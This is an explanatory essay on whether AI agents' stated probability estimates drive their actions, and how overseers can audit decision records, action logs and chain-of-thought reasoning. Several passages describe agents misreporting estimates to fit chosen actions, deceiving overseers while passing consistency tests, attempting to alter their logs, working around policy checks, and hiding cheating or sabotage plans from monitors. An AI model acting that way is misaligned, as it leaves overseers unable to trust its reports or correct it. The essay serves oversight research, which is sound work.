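Reasoning has greatly reduced one kind of bias in some models. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to match lists of words with social groups, such as career and family words with men's and women's names. A score of 1 meant that every match followed the stereotype and 0 meant no bias. With reasoning turned on, Claude Opus 4.1's average score over 15 stereotypes fell from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's o3, which reasons, scored 0.13, while GPT-4.1, which doesn't, scored 0.41. Scores for Gemini and Llama hardly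 changed. No model showed a similar fall on associations unrelated to social groups. Perhaps reasoning helps when training has already taught a model an explicit principle that it can apply to its first answer. A storage agent has no such principle for deciding whether its estimate of 2 per cent should have been 0.2 per cent.

### Giving the calculation a structure

*DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) made language models follow the steps of decision analysis, whereas the models discussed so far mostly chose their own way of reasoning. The model first lists the unknown factors that could affect the result, such as the weather, with a few possible values for each. It then rates each value on a six-step scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely", which a program converts into probabilities. To estimate how much the user would value each outcome, the program draws possible futures from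 those probabilities, pairs them with the options and has the model rank the pairs in batches. A standard statistical method turns the rankings into utilities. Finally, ordinary code, rather than the language model, calculates the expected utility of each option and picks the highest.

The researchers tested this on farming and investment problems. For farming, the model was given a 2021 government report on the American fruit market and had to choose the fruit that would bring in the most revenue the following year. GPT-4 with this structure chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for o1-preview, which used its own reasoning method. For choosing a share to hold for one month, the figures were 64 and 35 per cent. The two approaches cost about the same. Without the structure, models choosing from many options often did worse than random guessing, because their answers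 followed the report's tone and didn't account for other possible outcomes.

These models are now old, and the test was smaller than it looks. The 120 farming problems were all the possible combinations of the same seven fruits in the same year. The most profitable fruit was the right answer in 63 of them, so a method that always put that fruit first would have been right more than half the time, even if its other judgments were wrong. The share problems also used just seven shares and one month.

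The researchers also replaced each model's forecasts with equal probabilities for every value, which is a more informative test of stated probabilities. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 60 to 58 per cent and Gemini 1.5's from 48 to 46, but Claude 3's dropped from 41 to 33. For GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, most of the benefit seems to have come from comparing the options across several possible futures, and little from the probabilities themselves.

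*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) separates estimating from calculating more cleanly. In its simplest test, one of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can guess a box at once or check one first, but every check shrinks the prize by a known fraction. If each check cuts the prize by 30 per cent and one box has an 80 per cent chance of holding it, the agent should guess, because guessing is worth 0.8 and checking is worth at most 0.7. If the most likely box has only a 60 per cent chance, the agent should check that box. A programmer faces the same problem when choosing whether to fix a suspected bug or write a test for it first.

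The researchers ran a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 100 of these problems. The table shows how often its whole sequence of moves was the best possible.

| | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities not supplied | 11% | 23% |
| Probabilities supplied | 20% | 94% |

The top row is unsurprising, since a model can't calculate with probabilities it doesn't have. The bottom row is much better evidence for written calculation, because both versions of the model had all the information they needed, but only the one that could work through the numbers in writing used them properly.

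Gains were small on more realistic tasks, where the probabilities had to be estimated first. In one, the model could answer a factual question from memory or take a penalty to look it up. The model's own confidence had an average calibration error of 62 percentage points, which a correction fitted to earlier questions cut to 3. Giving the model its corrected confidence raised its average reward from 0.283 to 0.293. In the other task, the agent had to guess the format of a data file from its name, and could take a penalty to test its guess. Supplying probabilities from a small separate predictor raised the reward from 0.229 to 0.240, or from 0.259 to 0.268 for agents trained on the task.

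The agents' behaviour changed more than their rewards. After ordinary training, the agent always ran a test before trying its code, however large the penalty for testing. When given the probabilities, the trained agent tested more when a failed attempt carried a large penalty and less when the penalty was small. This flexibility would matter to a company whose costs change often. In both tasks, however, the good estimates came from outside the agent's reasoning.

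### What a late answer is worth

Writing takes time, and some decisions can't wait. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, measured the loss from this delay in a simulated laboratory, where a model decides whether to accept or reject samples of optical fibre or tiny semiconductor crystals. Accepting a good sample earns 1, accepting a bad one loses 1, and rejecting earns nothing, apart from small deductions for handling. The researchers built the simulation so they could calculate the best decision exactly, and they scored each answer by its regret, the expected value lost by not making that decision.

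With no deadline, thinking cut the average regret of Claude Haiku 5.5 from 0.268 to 0.057 over 1,200 decisions. Most of the improvement came from making one kind of mistake less often. Without thinking, the model often asked to continue work on a sample it should have accepted, because it hadn't worked out from the schedule that no time was left. Thinking added about 0.024 cents to the cost of each decision, so it is worth the money if a good sample is worth more than about a tenth of a cent. Higher thinking settings took longer and brought no detectable gain.

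Better models may gain less from writing out their reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a regret of 0.062 in its fast mode and 0.047 with thinking, a difference that could be due to chance. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) showed early signs of this. ChatGPT models solved most of a set of trick questions even when the prompt demanded the shortest possible answer.

The researchers then added deadlines, and the system automatically rejected the sample if an answer came late. With 60 seconds allowed, thinking earned Haiku 0.123 more per decision than answering directly. With 2.1 seconds, it earned only 0.005 more, because nearly half of its answers arrived too late.

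The late answers were also worth more on average. In another 1,200 decisions, 45 per cent of the thinking answers would have met the 2.1-second deadline. Those were worth 0.05 on average, while the late ones would have been worth 0.25. Nearly all the answers that arrived in time had used no thinking. The value per decision was therefore 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.02. Using the average value of all the answers, 0.16, would overestimate it as 0.45 × 0.16 = 0.07. Comparing only similar decisions reduced the overestimate to about double the true figure. The harder cases probably took longer and offered more to gain, so the study can't show how much the thinking itself contributed.

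Agents that reason in writing are more likely to miss deadlines when the server is busy. On a single processor running Qwen3-8B, 79 per cent of answers with written reasoning met a 45-second deadline when eight requests arrived together, but only 1.4 per cent did when 56 arrived together. Answers without written reasoning all met the deadline in both cases. A company that requires written reasoning from all its agents at once could therefore get some of the answers it most needs too late.

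One solution is to request a direct answer and a reasoned one at the same time, and use the reasoned one if it arrives before the deadline. When Barazandeh and colleagues replayed recorded answers under this rule, it did slightly better on average than the better of the two modes alone, but cost 1.78 times as much as requesting only the reasoned answer. In a live test, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

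The default action matters as much as the deadline. Rejecting a good sample wastes it, but accepting a bad one by default would be much worse. For the storage agent, the natural default is to leave the folder alone, and few clean-ups are so urgent that a minute's thought would matter. But an agent may have only two seconds to decide whether to block a suspicious payment. In that case, the developer could work out the break-even probability in advance, as Raiffa wanted done for doctors' reference books, so that the agent only has to compare its own estimate with that threshold.

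### Different steps of the same decision

Even a single folder involves more than one kind of task. Deciding whether "scan_0047" looks like a contract is a recognition task, and the puzzle experiments give some reason to let the agent answer before it explains. If the company has scans that people have labelled, it can test both answering first and explaining first, and keep the more accurate order. To find out who owns the folder, the agent should search before it reasons about the owner.

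The evidence that writing out a calculation helps is strongest for arithmetic, such as comparing a 2 per cent risk of losing 5,000 pounds with asking a question that costs 10 pounds. A few lines of code can also do that sum in under a second. More writing has helped least with estimating the 2 per cent itself. A correction fitted to past folders, like the one Ding and colleagues used for factual questions, is more likely to improve that estimate than another page of reasons.

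## Whether agents act on the numbers they state

An agent can write down a risk of 2 per cent, work out that it should ask, and then act for some other reason. People often get the reasons for their own choices wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected them when asked.

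In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. One solution was to fasten a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. Most people didn't think of this until Maier casually set a cord moving. They then typically solved the problem within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third credited his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first watched him twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found didn't help, and all of them credited the twirling instead of the swinging cord.

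Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them, much as an outsider would. The explanation is right only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. They admit they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' explanations. Other psychologists, notably Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, defended some kinds of verbal report, especially those people give while still working on a problem. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, treats this dispute as typical of how polarised views of introspection had become.

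An agent states a required estimate before it acts, so the estimate can't be a faulty memory of the decision, but it could still be a plausible figure that has little to do with the choice. Researchers have therefore measured belief-action consistency, the degree to which an agent's actions follow from the probabilities it states.

### Two tests of a stated probability

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed two tests that don't require the overseer to know what the agent values. The first checks whether the agent's choices help predict the outcome beyond what its stated probabilities already predict.

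Suppose an agent gives each of 1,000 folders a 2 per cent chance of being needed, deletes 500 and asks about the other 500. If people turn out to need 10 folders from each group, the agent's choices were no better than its estimates at identifying the folders people needed. If they need 2 of the deleted folders and 18 of the others, the agent must have responded to some sign of importance that it left out of its estimates.

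In symbols, let θ be the outcome (1 if someone needs the folder, 0 if nobody does), p the stated probability and a the action. The agent passes if

P(θ = 1 | p, a) = P(θ = 1 | p)

so that, for anyone who already knows the stated probability, the action carries no further information about the outcome. The probability doesn't have to be accurate. If people needed 50 folders from each group, the true risk would be 10 per cent and the agent would be badly calibrated, but it would still pass.

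An agent that wrote random numbers and acted at random would also pass the first test, so a second is needed. As the agent's stated probability of an event rises, its choices should shift towards actions that do relatively well when the event happens. For each action, let d be its value if someone needs the folder minus its value if nobody does. With the company's figures, d is −5,000 pounds for deleting the folder, −60 for asking and 0 for leaving it alone. So as the stated probability that someone needs the folder rises, the agent should move from deleting it to asking, and then to leaving it alone.

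Let q(a, p) be the share of cases in which the agent takes action a after stating p. The sum of q(a, p) × d(a) over all the actions must never fall as p rises. Suppose an agent deletes 10 per cent of the folders it rates at 1 per cent risk and asks about the rest. The sum is 0.1 × (−5,000) + 0.9 × (−60) = −554. If it deletes half of the folders it rates at 5 per cent risk and asks about the other half, the sum drops to −2,530, so the agent fails. An overseer who doesn't know the agent's values can search for any d that would make the sum rise with p, and the agent fails only if none exists.

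Yamin and colleagues prove that, without assuming what the agent values, an outside observer can check nothing beyond what the two tests cover together. An agent passes both if and only if a nearly rational decision-maker who believed the stated probabilities could have made the same choices. "Nearly rational" here means favouring options with higher expected value, but sometimes choosing at random or sticking to a habit.

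### How four models did

The four models, also used in the same team's study of inferred values, were GPT-5 at two levels of effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model diagnosed heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children, which gives 16 combinations of model and task. In each combination, the model saw each of 200 cases five times. It estimated the probability of disease in one conversation and made its decision in another, so that writing the number couldn't influence the decision.

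All 16 combinations failed the first test. The models' choices contained information about the patients' true condition that their probabilities lacked, even after recalibration. To measure the gap, the researchers predicted each patient's condition from the probability alone and then from the probability and the choice together. Adding the choice reduced the squared error by an average of 15 per cent for Llama and by 5 or 6 per cent for each of the others. The reduction varied widely between tasks. It averaged only 2 per cent for fever but ranged from 10 to 22 per cent for heart disease, where DeepSeek-R1 had the largest.

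Results were better on the second test. Nine combinations clearly passed, six neither clearly passed nor clearly failed, and only Llama on fever clearly failed. So the stated probabilities were a useful but incomplete guide to what the models did.

Probabilities can be useful in this way even if they contradict one another. The chance that a patient has a disease should equal the average of the chances with and without some further symptom, weighted by how likely the symptom is. The models' answers usually departed from this rule by much more than an ordinary statistical program's did. Models that did well on the two decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

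Even an agent that passes both tests may be misreporting. Suppose it decides, for reasons of its own, which folders to delete and which to ask about, then writes 0.1 per cent for the first group and 2 per cent for the second. The action adds no information beyond the number, and the choices shift in the right order, so the agent passes both tests even though it derived its numbers from its choices. An overseer might catch it by checking calibration, if people turn out to need far more than one in 1,000 of the deleted folders. But Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deceive an overseer and still pass.

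### Confidence that changes nothing

Some models hardly use their stated confidence. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let ten models answer or skip each question. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and skipping earned nothing. If a model's confidence is c, answering has an expected score of c − (1 − c)λ, so the model should answer only when c is at least λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is about 91 per cent for a penalty of 10 points and 99 per cent for a penalty of 100.

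As the researchers raised the penalty from 0.1 to 100, the models' stated confidence hardly changed, which is appropriate because the penalty does not affect whether an answer is correct. But the models also kept answering almost every question. On a set of extremely hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 mini stated an average confidence of 67 per cent, and only 26 per cent of its decisions were the ones its confidence implied. Adding an instruction to use the stated confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

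The researchers then applied the formula to the models' stated confidence, overriding the models' decisions. This raised every model's score on the hard questions. GPT-5 mini's went from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Even so, the models were so overconfident that all ten still scored below 0, which is what they would have scored by skipping every question. Forcing an agent to act on its estimate can prevent some losses, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

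Other experiments have found a much closer connection between models' estimates and their actions. In the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the models followed their own estimates consistently enough for the researchers to calculate how risk-averse each one was. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that altering the internal signals associated with a model's confidence changed how often it declined to answer. The change in confidence accounted for about two-thirds of this effect. Stated confidence also helped predict when each of the four models would decline, although it was worse than another measure of confidence at predicting whether an answer was right.

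These results may differ because some models had more to work out than others. In the contract experiment, the threshold was an obvious 50 per cent. In part of the experiment on internal confidence, the prompt stated the threshold. Wang and colleagues' models had to derive it from the penalty and then apply it.

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* provides some support for this explanation, though from older models such as GPT-4o. The researchers read 100 responses to science questions that carried rewards and penalties, and found expected-value calculations in only 4, all of them correct. When the models faced a similar choice as a simple gamble on which of four boxes held a prize, 95 of 100 responses included a calculation. So the models could do the arithmetic but seldom did it when they also had a science question to answer. In one response, a model was 95 per cent confident of an answer that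 would earn 1 point if right and lose 8 if wrong. It concluded that the potential loss outweighed the gain, although the expected value of answering was 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points.

Listing the steps in a single prompt barely helped. When a wrong answer lost 8 points, asking for the answer, the confidence and the decision in three separate prompts raised the average score on the hardest questions from −3.5 to −1.3. The models would still have scored higher by declining every question.

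### Training models to follow their own estimates

A decision record shows an agent's stated probability next to its action. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested this arrangement on six small open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, the largest with 12 billion parameters. In one case, a student had passed none of their courses. Given only the evidence, the model first estimated the chance that the student would drop out. Then, in a new conversation, it saw the same evidence and the costs of each mistake, stated the probability again and chose whether to offer support. If unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to help a student who drops out costs 1,000, the break-even probability is 100/1,100, or 9.1 per cent, so a model that states 15 per cent should offer support.

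When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same answer, and larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Asking for a calculation first cut the share of contradictory decisions to between 5 and 8 per cent for Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models. For the other three models, the share was at least 15 per cent even with a calculation or a worked example to follow.

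An overseer can spot a contradiction by comparing the two entries in the record, but it is harder to tell when an agent has adjusted a probability to suit the stakes. A student's chance of dropping out doesn't depend on what support would cost, yet the models changed their estimates once they saw the costs. After allowing for random variation between answers, the typical change was 16 to 24 percentage points with direct answers and 10 to 27 with a calculation or a worked example. A storage agent might similarly lower its estimate from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent after learning how much deletion would save. Its decision to delete would then follow from the number in the record. To detect the change, the overseer would need an estimate made before the agent saw the stakes.

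The models also often failed to identify missing information. In half of a second set of cases, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, such as a statement that the intervention would take 45 minutes. The models had to identify which costs were missing, if any. When they answered directly, they were right in only 11 to 43 per cent of cases. Calculating first or following an example helped the larger models, but none exceeded 87 per cent. A storage agent with this weakness could fill in a whole table without detecting that the value of the files was missing from its information.

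Training reduced all these failures. The researchers trained each model on its own original estimates, paired with the actions those estimates implied. Afterwards, the actions of Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models contradicted their estimates less than 2 per cent of the time when the models wrote out a calculation and the costs were presented in a form used in training. The models were less reliable when the costs were presented in a new form, such as a bet or a trade. On the least familiar forms, three of the six models did worse than they had with a good prompt and no training.

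Dividing the work between two trained models gave the best results. The first checked whether any cost was missing, and the second made the decision if none was. For five of the six model types, the pair got the whole task right 88 to 99 per cent of the time. But the training only taught the models to act on their own estimates, whether or not those were accurate. All six model types were small, so frontier models may contradict themselves much less often.

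### Correct reasoning, wrong action

By April 2025 researchers had also found agents working out the right action and then taking a different one. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 2 27B press buttons with unknown average payouts. The prompt asked it to use a standard method, which scores each button by its average payout so far plus a bonus if it has rarely been tried, and to press the button with the highest score. In its written calculations, the model identified the correct button 87 per cent of the time. Even then, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it pressed the best button among those it had already tried. When the researchers made it try every button once at the start, it did almost as well as the standard method.

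*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) reports a much newer experiment that comes closer to the proposed requirement, because the agent must write down its reasons before every order. The agent manages an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Shipping a unit by sea costs 4 dollars and takes three weeks, air freight costs 15 dollars and takes one, and every unit of unmet demand costs 20 dollars. Six hidden conditions can change during a run: customer demand, supplier reliability, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. The agent sees only symptoms, such as longer waits for a berth. It can respond by changing the order or the route, locking in a freight price, paying for air freight or inspecting a batch.

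The agent must place an order and write a rationale for it before the simulation moves on to the next week. Another language model then reads each rationale and notes which problems the agent mentioned. This lets the researchers distinguish an agent that missed a problem from one that saw it and responded badly.

They scored costs against two computer programs. One follows a simple restocking rule and ignores every warning sign. The other sees the same weekly information as the agent, updates the probability of each hidden problem, simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest action from a short list. (It has one advantage, which is that it knows the true probabilities built into the simulation.) An agent's skill score is

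(cost of the simple rule − agent's cost) / (cost of the simple rule − cost of the forecasting program)

In one run, costs were $9,101 for the simple rule, $6,932 for the forecasting program and $8,539 for Claude Sonnet 5. Compared with the simple rule, Sonnet saved $562 and the program saved $2,169, so Sonnet's score was 562/2,169, or 0.26. An agent that scores below 0 would have saved money by ignoring the symptoms and following the simple rule.

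| Model | Hidden problems named | Average delay in weeks | Average skill score | Runs cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

Each of the four models named 84 to 88 per cent of the problems, usually in the week the problem began. The two that named them fastest had the worst skill scores. An overseer who graded only the diagnoses in the rationales would have rated the four about equally.

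Some of the losses came from doing too little. In the run described above, Sonnet correctly reported congestion at the port and stopped ordering by sea. Later, when it had run out of stock, it wrote that 104 units were already on the way and that ordering more would only add to an oversized pipeline. Those units were held up by the congestion it had reported. It finished with four weeks of empty shelves, each costing between 660 and 823 dollars. The forecasting program kept placing small orders, which arrived as the port cleared.

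Other losses came from doing too much. When the canal closed for two weeks, DeepSeek diagnosed the closure correctly, locked in freight prices for four weeks and paid for air freight. It also ordered 80 more units, although customers were buying about 20 a week and 117 were already on the way. After the canal reopened, the company still had to pay for the extra stock and the protection against the closure. The skill score for that run was −1.45.

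The models also ran out of stock in 24 to 34 per cent of the weeks in which they had correctly named a problem. Naming problems may still have helped, because severe problems are both easier to notice and more likely to cause shortages, and a shortage may result from an order placed weeks earlier. Deb and Krishnan ran each model only once on each of the 50 simulations, so the results of single runs are uncertain.

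The rationales did not have to contain probabilities or expected values, so the experiment doesn't show how a full table would have worked. Sonnet's order did follow from its written reason, that 104 units would soon arrive. But those units were stuck, and a person who read the reason could have pointed this out. DeepSeek's diagnosis was right, but it did not justify such an expensive response. A table that compared the cost of the response with the expected loss might have exposed this, provided the figures were sound.

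### When the choice settles

The timing of an estimate also matters. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the process that led to the answer, but an agent may choose early and keep writing. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied when a choice forms by having OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b navigate a grid. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, and it reasoned in writing before each move. The researchers cut the reasoning off at many points and made the model pick a direction immediately.

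The model's preferred move changed six times on average before settling, at a median of 49 per cent of the way through the reasoning. When the text contained an explicit decision, the preference had almost always settled beforehand, typically 523 tokens earlier. If a storage agent behaves the same way, a probability stated near the end of a long chain of thought may describe a choice the agent has already made.

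The written reasoning still affected the choice. When Okcu and colleagues showed the model one situation with part of its reasoning about another, it usually favoured the move that matched the reasoning. It gave that move an average probability of 60 to 67 per cent, compared with 13 to 17 per cent for the move it had originally made in the situation shown.

The researchers added one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. This switched the model's preference every time if the probability of the eventual move was still below 70 per cent, and in 62.5 per cent of cases if it was already 95 per cent or more. A neutral sentence changed the preference less than 10 per cent of the time.

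In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still tried to walk into it. More generally, when its preferred move changed, the accuracy of its answers about the grid rarely changed at the same time. This was one small model in a simple world, and cutting off its reasoning may have led to choices it would not otherwise have made. But the experiment shows that text can influence an action without fully explaining it.

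### What a stated estimate proves

Suppose a record shows that an agent estimated a 2 per cent risk and decided to ask first. The estimate may have led it to ask. Or the agent may have noticed an absent employee's name on the folder, decided to ask, and then written an estimate to fit that decision. The name may also have led separately to both the estimate and the question. We can't tell which explanation is right from one matching record, and a thousand such records would mainly show that the numbers are good predictors of what the agent does.

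A mismatch is more informative. If the agent writes 2 per cent and deletes the folder, it did not apply the company's values to its own estimate. It may have used different values, made an arithmetic mistake or ignored the number. The overseer can see that something went wrong without knowing which of these happened.

An overseer who can edit the text the agent reads could test more directly whether the stated number affects the decision, much as Okcu and colleagues did. The overseer would take the record with the 2 per cent risk, change the figure to 0.1 per cent and let the agent continue from there. If the agent now deletes the folder, the number can change its decision. If it still asks, something else was enough to make it ask. Repeating this with several hundred records would show how often the number changes the decision, at least for decisions of that kind and if the agent doesn't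 notice the edits.

Writing down an estimate can also change the agent's decision, because the estimate becomes part of the model's input. In the study of inferred values, for example, GPT-5's decisions changed when the prompt included its own earlier estimates. An agent that acts on the estimates it is required to state might therefore have decided differently without the requirement.

A developer could ensure that the estimate determines whether a deletion goes ahead by having ordinary code block any deletion unless the stated risk is below 0.2 per cent. The code couldn't establish why the agent wrote 0.1 per cent, though.

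## What an overseer can learn from the stated estimates

An overseer who can't find out why an agent wrote 0.1 per cent can still check whether the figure is plausible and whether the decision follows from it. Some checks need only the decision record, but others need the results of thousands of decisions.

### Auditing one deletion

In one example record, the agent estimated a 0.1 per cent chance that someone needed a folder and deleted it. The agent's table lists expected values of 55 pounds for deleting the folder, 49.94 for asking and 0 for leaving it alone. As evidence, the agent wrote that nobody had opened the folder for 14 months and that its owner had left the company.

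The arithmetic is the easiest thing to check, and these sums are right. The agent used the company's figures for the saving, the loss and the question, and it chose the option with the highest value. Ordinary code can check all this for every record with very little computation, though it can't detect a bad estimate. It would catch a misplaced decimal point, a loss of 500 pounds where the company had set 5,000, or an agent that ignored its own table, as small models often did in Yamin and colleagues' tests.

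The overseer should start from the break-even probability of about 0.2 per cent, above which asking is better than deleting. If the agent's estimate is right, deleting the folder is worth only about 5 pounds more to the company than asking first, but if the true risk is 2 per cent, it is worth about 89 pounds less. The overseer therefore needs to know what evidence puts the risk for this folder below 0.2 per cent.

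If the company's past records show that people need 2 per cent of folders overall, the evidence about a particular folder must cut the odds that it is needed about tenfold before deletion becomes the better choice, and about twentyfold to justify an estimate of 0.1 per cent. Suppose 90 per cent of unneeded folders have gone unopened for 14 months, compared with 30 per cent of needed ones. A folder unopened for that long is then less likely to be needed, because the odds are divided by three and the risk falls to about 0.7 per cent. If former employees also own 40 per cent of the unneeded folders but only 10 per cent of the needed ones, ownership by a former employee divides the odds by four.

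The two clues overlap, because people who have left the company don't open their old folders. Dividing the odds by 12 treats the clues as unrelated and so counts the same evidence twice. It brings the risk down to 0.17 per cent, just low enough for deletion, but the true risk could easily be above the break-even point, so the agent should probably have asked first.

The table may also leave out the best option. If the company can archive the folder for 3 pounds and retrieve it for another 20, archiving is worth 57 − 0.001 × 20 = 56.98 pounds, nearly 2 pounds more than deletion. It beats deletion at any risk above 0.06 per cent. Missing outcomes are harder to notice, because someone who has just read the agent's list tends to think about what is on it. The overseer could ask another person to look at the folder and list possible harms, then compare that list with the agent's. A list of past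 incidents would help identify harms that have happened before.

A second estimate of the risk is independent only if whoever makes it hasn't seen the first. Another model can provide one cheaply. If its estimate is 1 per cent, the two fall on opposite sides of the break-even point, which is reason enough to ask about the folder. Agreement is weaker evidence, since models trained on similar data may make the same mistake. A person might make a better estimate, but if it takes 10 pounds' worth of their time, the agent might as well ask about the folder instead. Human estimates make more sense for a small sample of records, or for decisions with much more at stake.

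### How many results it takes

An overseer can also group the records by stated risk and count how often people needed the folders. If the agent rated 500 folders at 2 per cent, people should need about 10 of them. Anything from 4 to 16 would be unremarkable, but 25 would mean the agent was understating the risk.

Checking a low risk takes far more records. If each folder has the same risk r and the cases are independent, the chance of no harm in n deletions is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a risk of 0.2 per cent and 1,500 deletions, this is 0.998¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. That is why the company needed 1,500 harmless cases before it could rely on the points score. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which says that after n cases with no harm, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on r is about 3/n.

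The table gives the approximate number of cases needed for 95 per cent confidence that the true risk is below each level. More cases are needed if any harm occurs.

| Risk to rule out | No harm seen | One harm seen | Two harms seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 0.2% | 1,500 | 2,370 | 3,150 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 |

Even a good agent may fail such a test. If the true risk is exactly 0.1 per cent, as the agent estimated, there is only a 22 per cent chance that all 1,500 deletions will be harmless. With 10,000 deletions, the company could tolerate up to 12 harmful ones and still conclude that the risk was below 0.2 per cent, and the agent would have about a 79 per cent chance of passing.

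The cases also have to be independent. If 1,500 folders all come from one closed project, a single auditor might need every one of them, so the company learns little more from all of them than it would from one. A month without complaints doesn't prove that a deletion was harmless.

The company can avoid that uncertainty by testing the agent before letting it delete anything. For a trial period, the agent would write down its estimate and its preferred action, then ask about every folder anyway. If the 0.1 per cent estimate is right, asking about 1,500 folders would cost the company about 7,600 pounds more than deleting them straight away.

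Few companies could test a risk of one in a million against past outcomes, because they would need about three million harmless cases. When an error could destroy a customer database, the overseer can't rely on a good record of past decisions. Keeping a backup is better because it makes the error much less harmful.

### What action logs show without the estimates

An ordinary action log might show that an agent deleted a folder at 14:05 but not how risky the agent judged the deletion to be. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) list what an auditor must establish after an agent acts: what it did, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who or what was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They argue that most current systems don't allow an auditor to answer the basic questions with confidence.

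One missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. To check the rule "ask before deleting anything you did not create", an auditor needs to know who created each file and whether anyone approved the deletion. If the log doesn't record who created the files, the auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rule, a case Nian and colleagues call undecidable. A rule that allows deletion only below a stated risk of 0.2 per cent is also undecidable from a log that contains no estimates, and a decision record would supply them.

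The log should include failed attempts too. In an example from the paper, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the new version. An auditor who sees only the final email can't tell whether the agent sent it on the first try or was working around the policy. If code blocks a deletion because the agent estimated a 1 per cent risk, and the agent then states 0.1 per cent for the same folder, the overseer needs to see both figures.

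The overseer can check the decision record against the action log. An agent might record a decision to delete one folder and then run a command that deletes three. When several agents work together, the log should also show which agent started the task and which tool carried it out. Otherwise the overseer may blame the last agent in the chain for an instruction it received from another.

Stated estimates are useful to an overseer only if nobody can change the records undetected. A hash chain guards against this by including in each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks the link to the next. Digital signatures let outsiders check the record without trusting the system that produced it. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking actions before they ran and keeping tamper-evident records added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. They also found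 617 security problems in six prominent open-source agent projects.

OpenAI reported that some of its agents had tried to alter their logs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The agents' reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and the independent evaluator METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. Given these attempts, a company should store the records where the agent can't edit them. That will preserve what the agent originally wrote, including any false estimates.

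### What the agent's reasoning adds

An overseer may also have the agent's chain of thought. This can improve monitorability, which is how well an overseer can tell from the available evidence what an AI system is doing and why. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, explains both the promise and the weakness of this evidence. It points out that a transformer can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the next piece of text, so for a long enough chain of reasoning it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. People can usually understand what it writes.

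On easier tasks, a model may still write down its reasoning out of habit, and some models have revealed in this way that they were about to cheat or sabotage a task. But a model that doesn't need to write down its reasoning can leave such plans out, so Korbak and colleagues warn that harmless-looking reasoning on these tasks is not strong evidence of safety. Deciding whether to delete a folder probably takes little reasoning, so the storage agent's explanation is not strong evidence either. Planning to move a company's entire archive might require much more written reasoning.

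Reading the agent's reasoning is still useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, found that monitors did better when they could also see the model's reasoning about follow-up questions. For example, an overseer could ask the storage agent why it wrote 0.1 per cent and not 1 per cent, and check any new facts in the reply.

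This kind of evidence is getting weaker. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what appeared in their reasoning, which suggested that they might also struggle to hide things there. Two later reports came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) used 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

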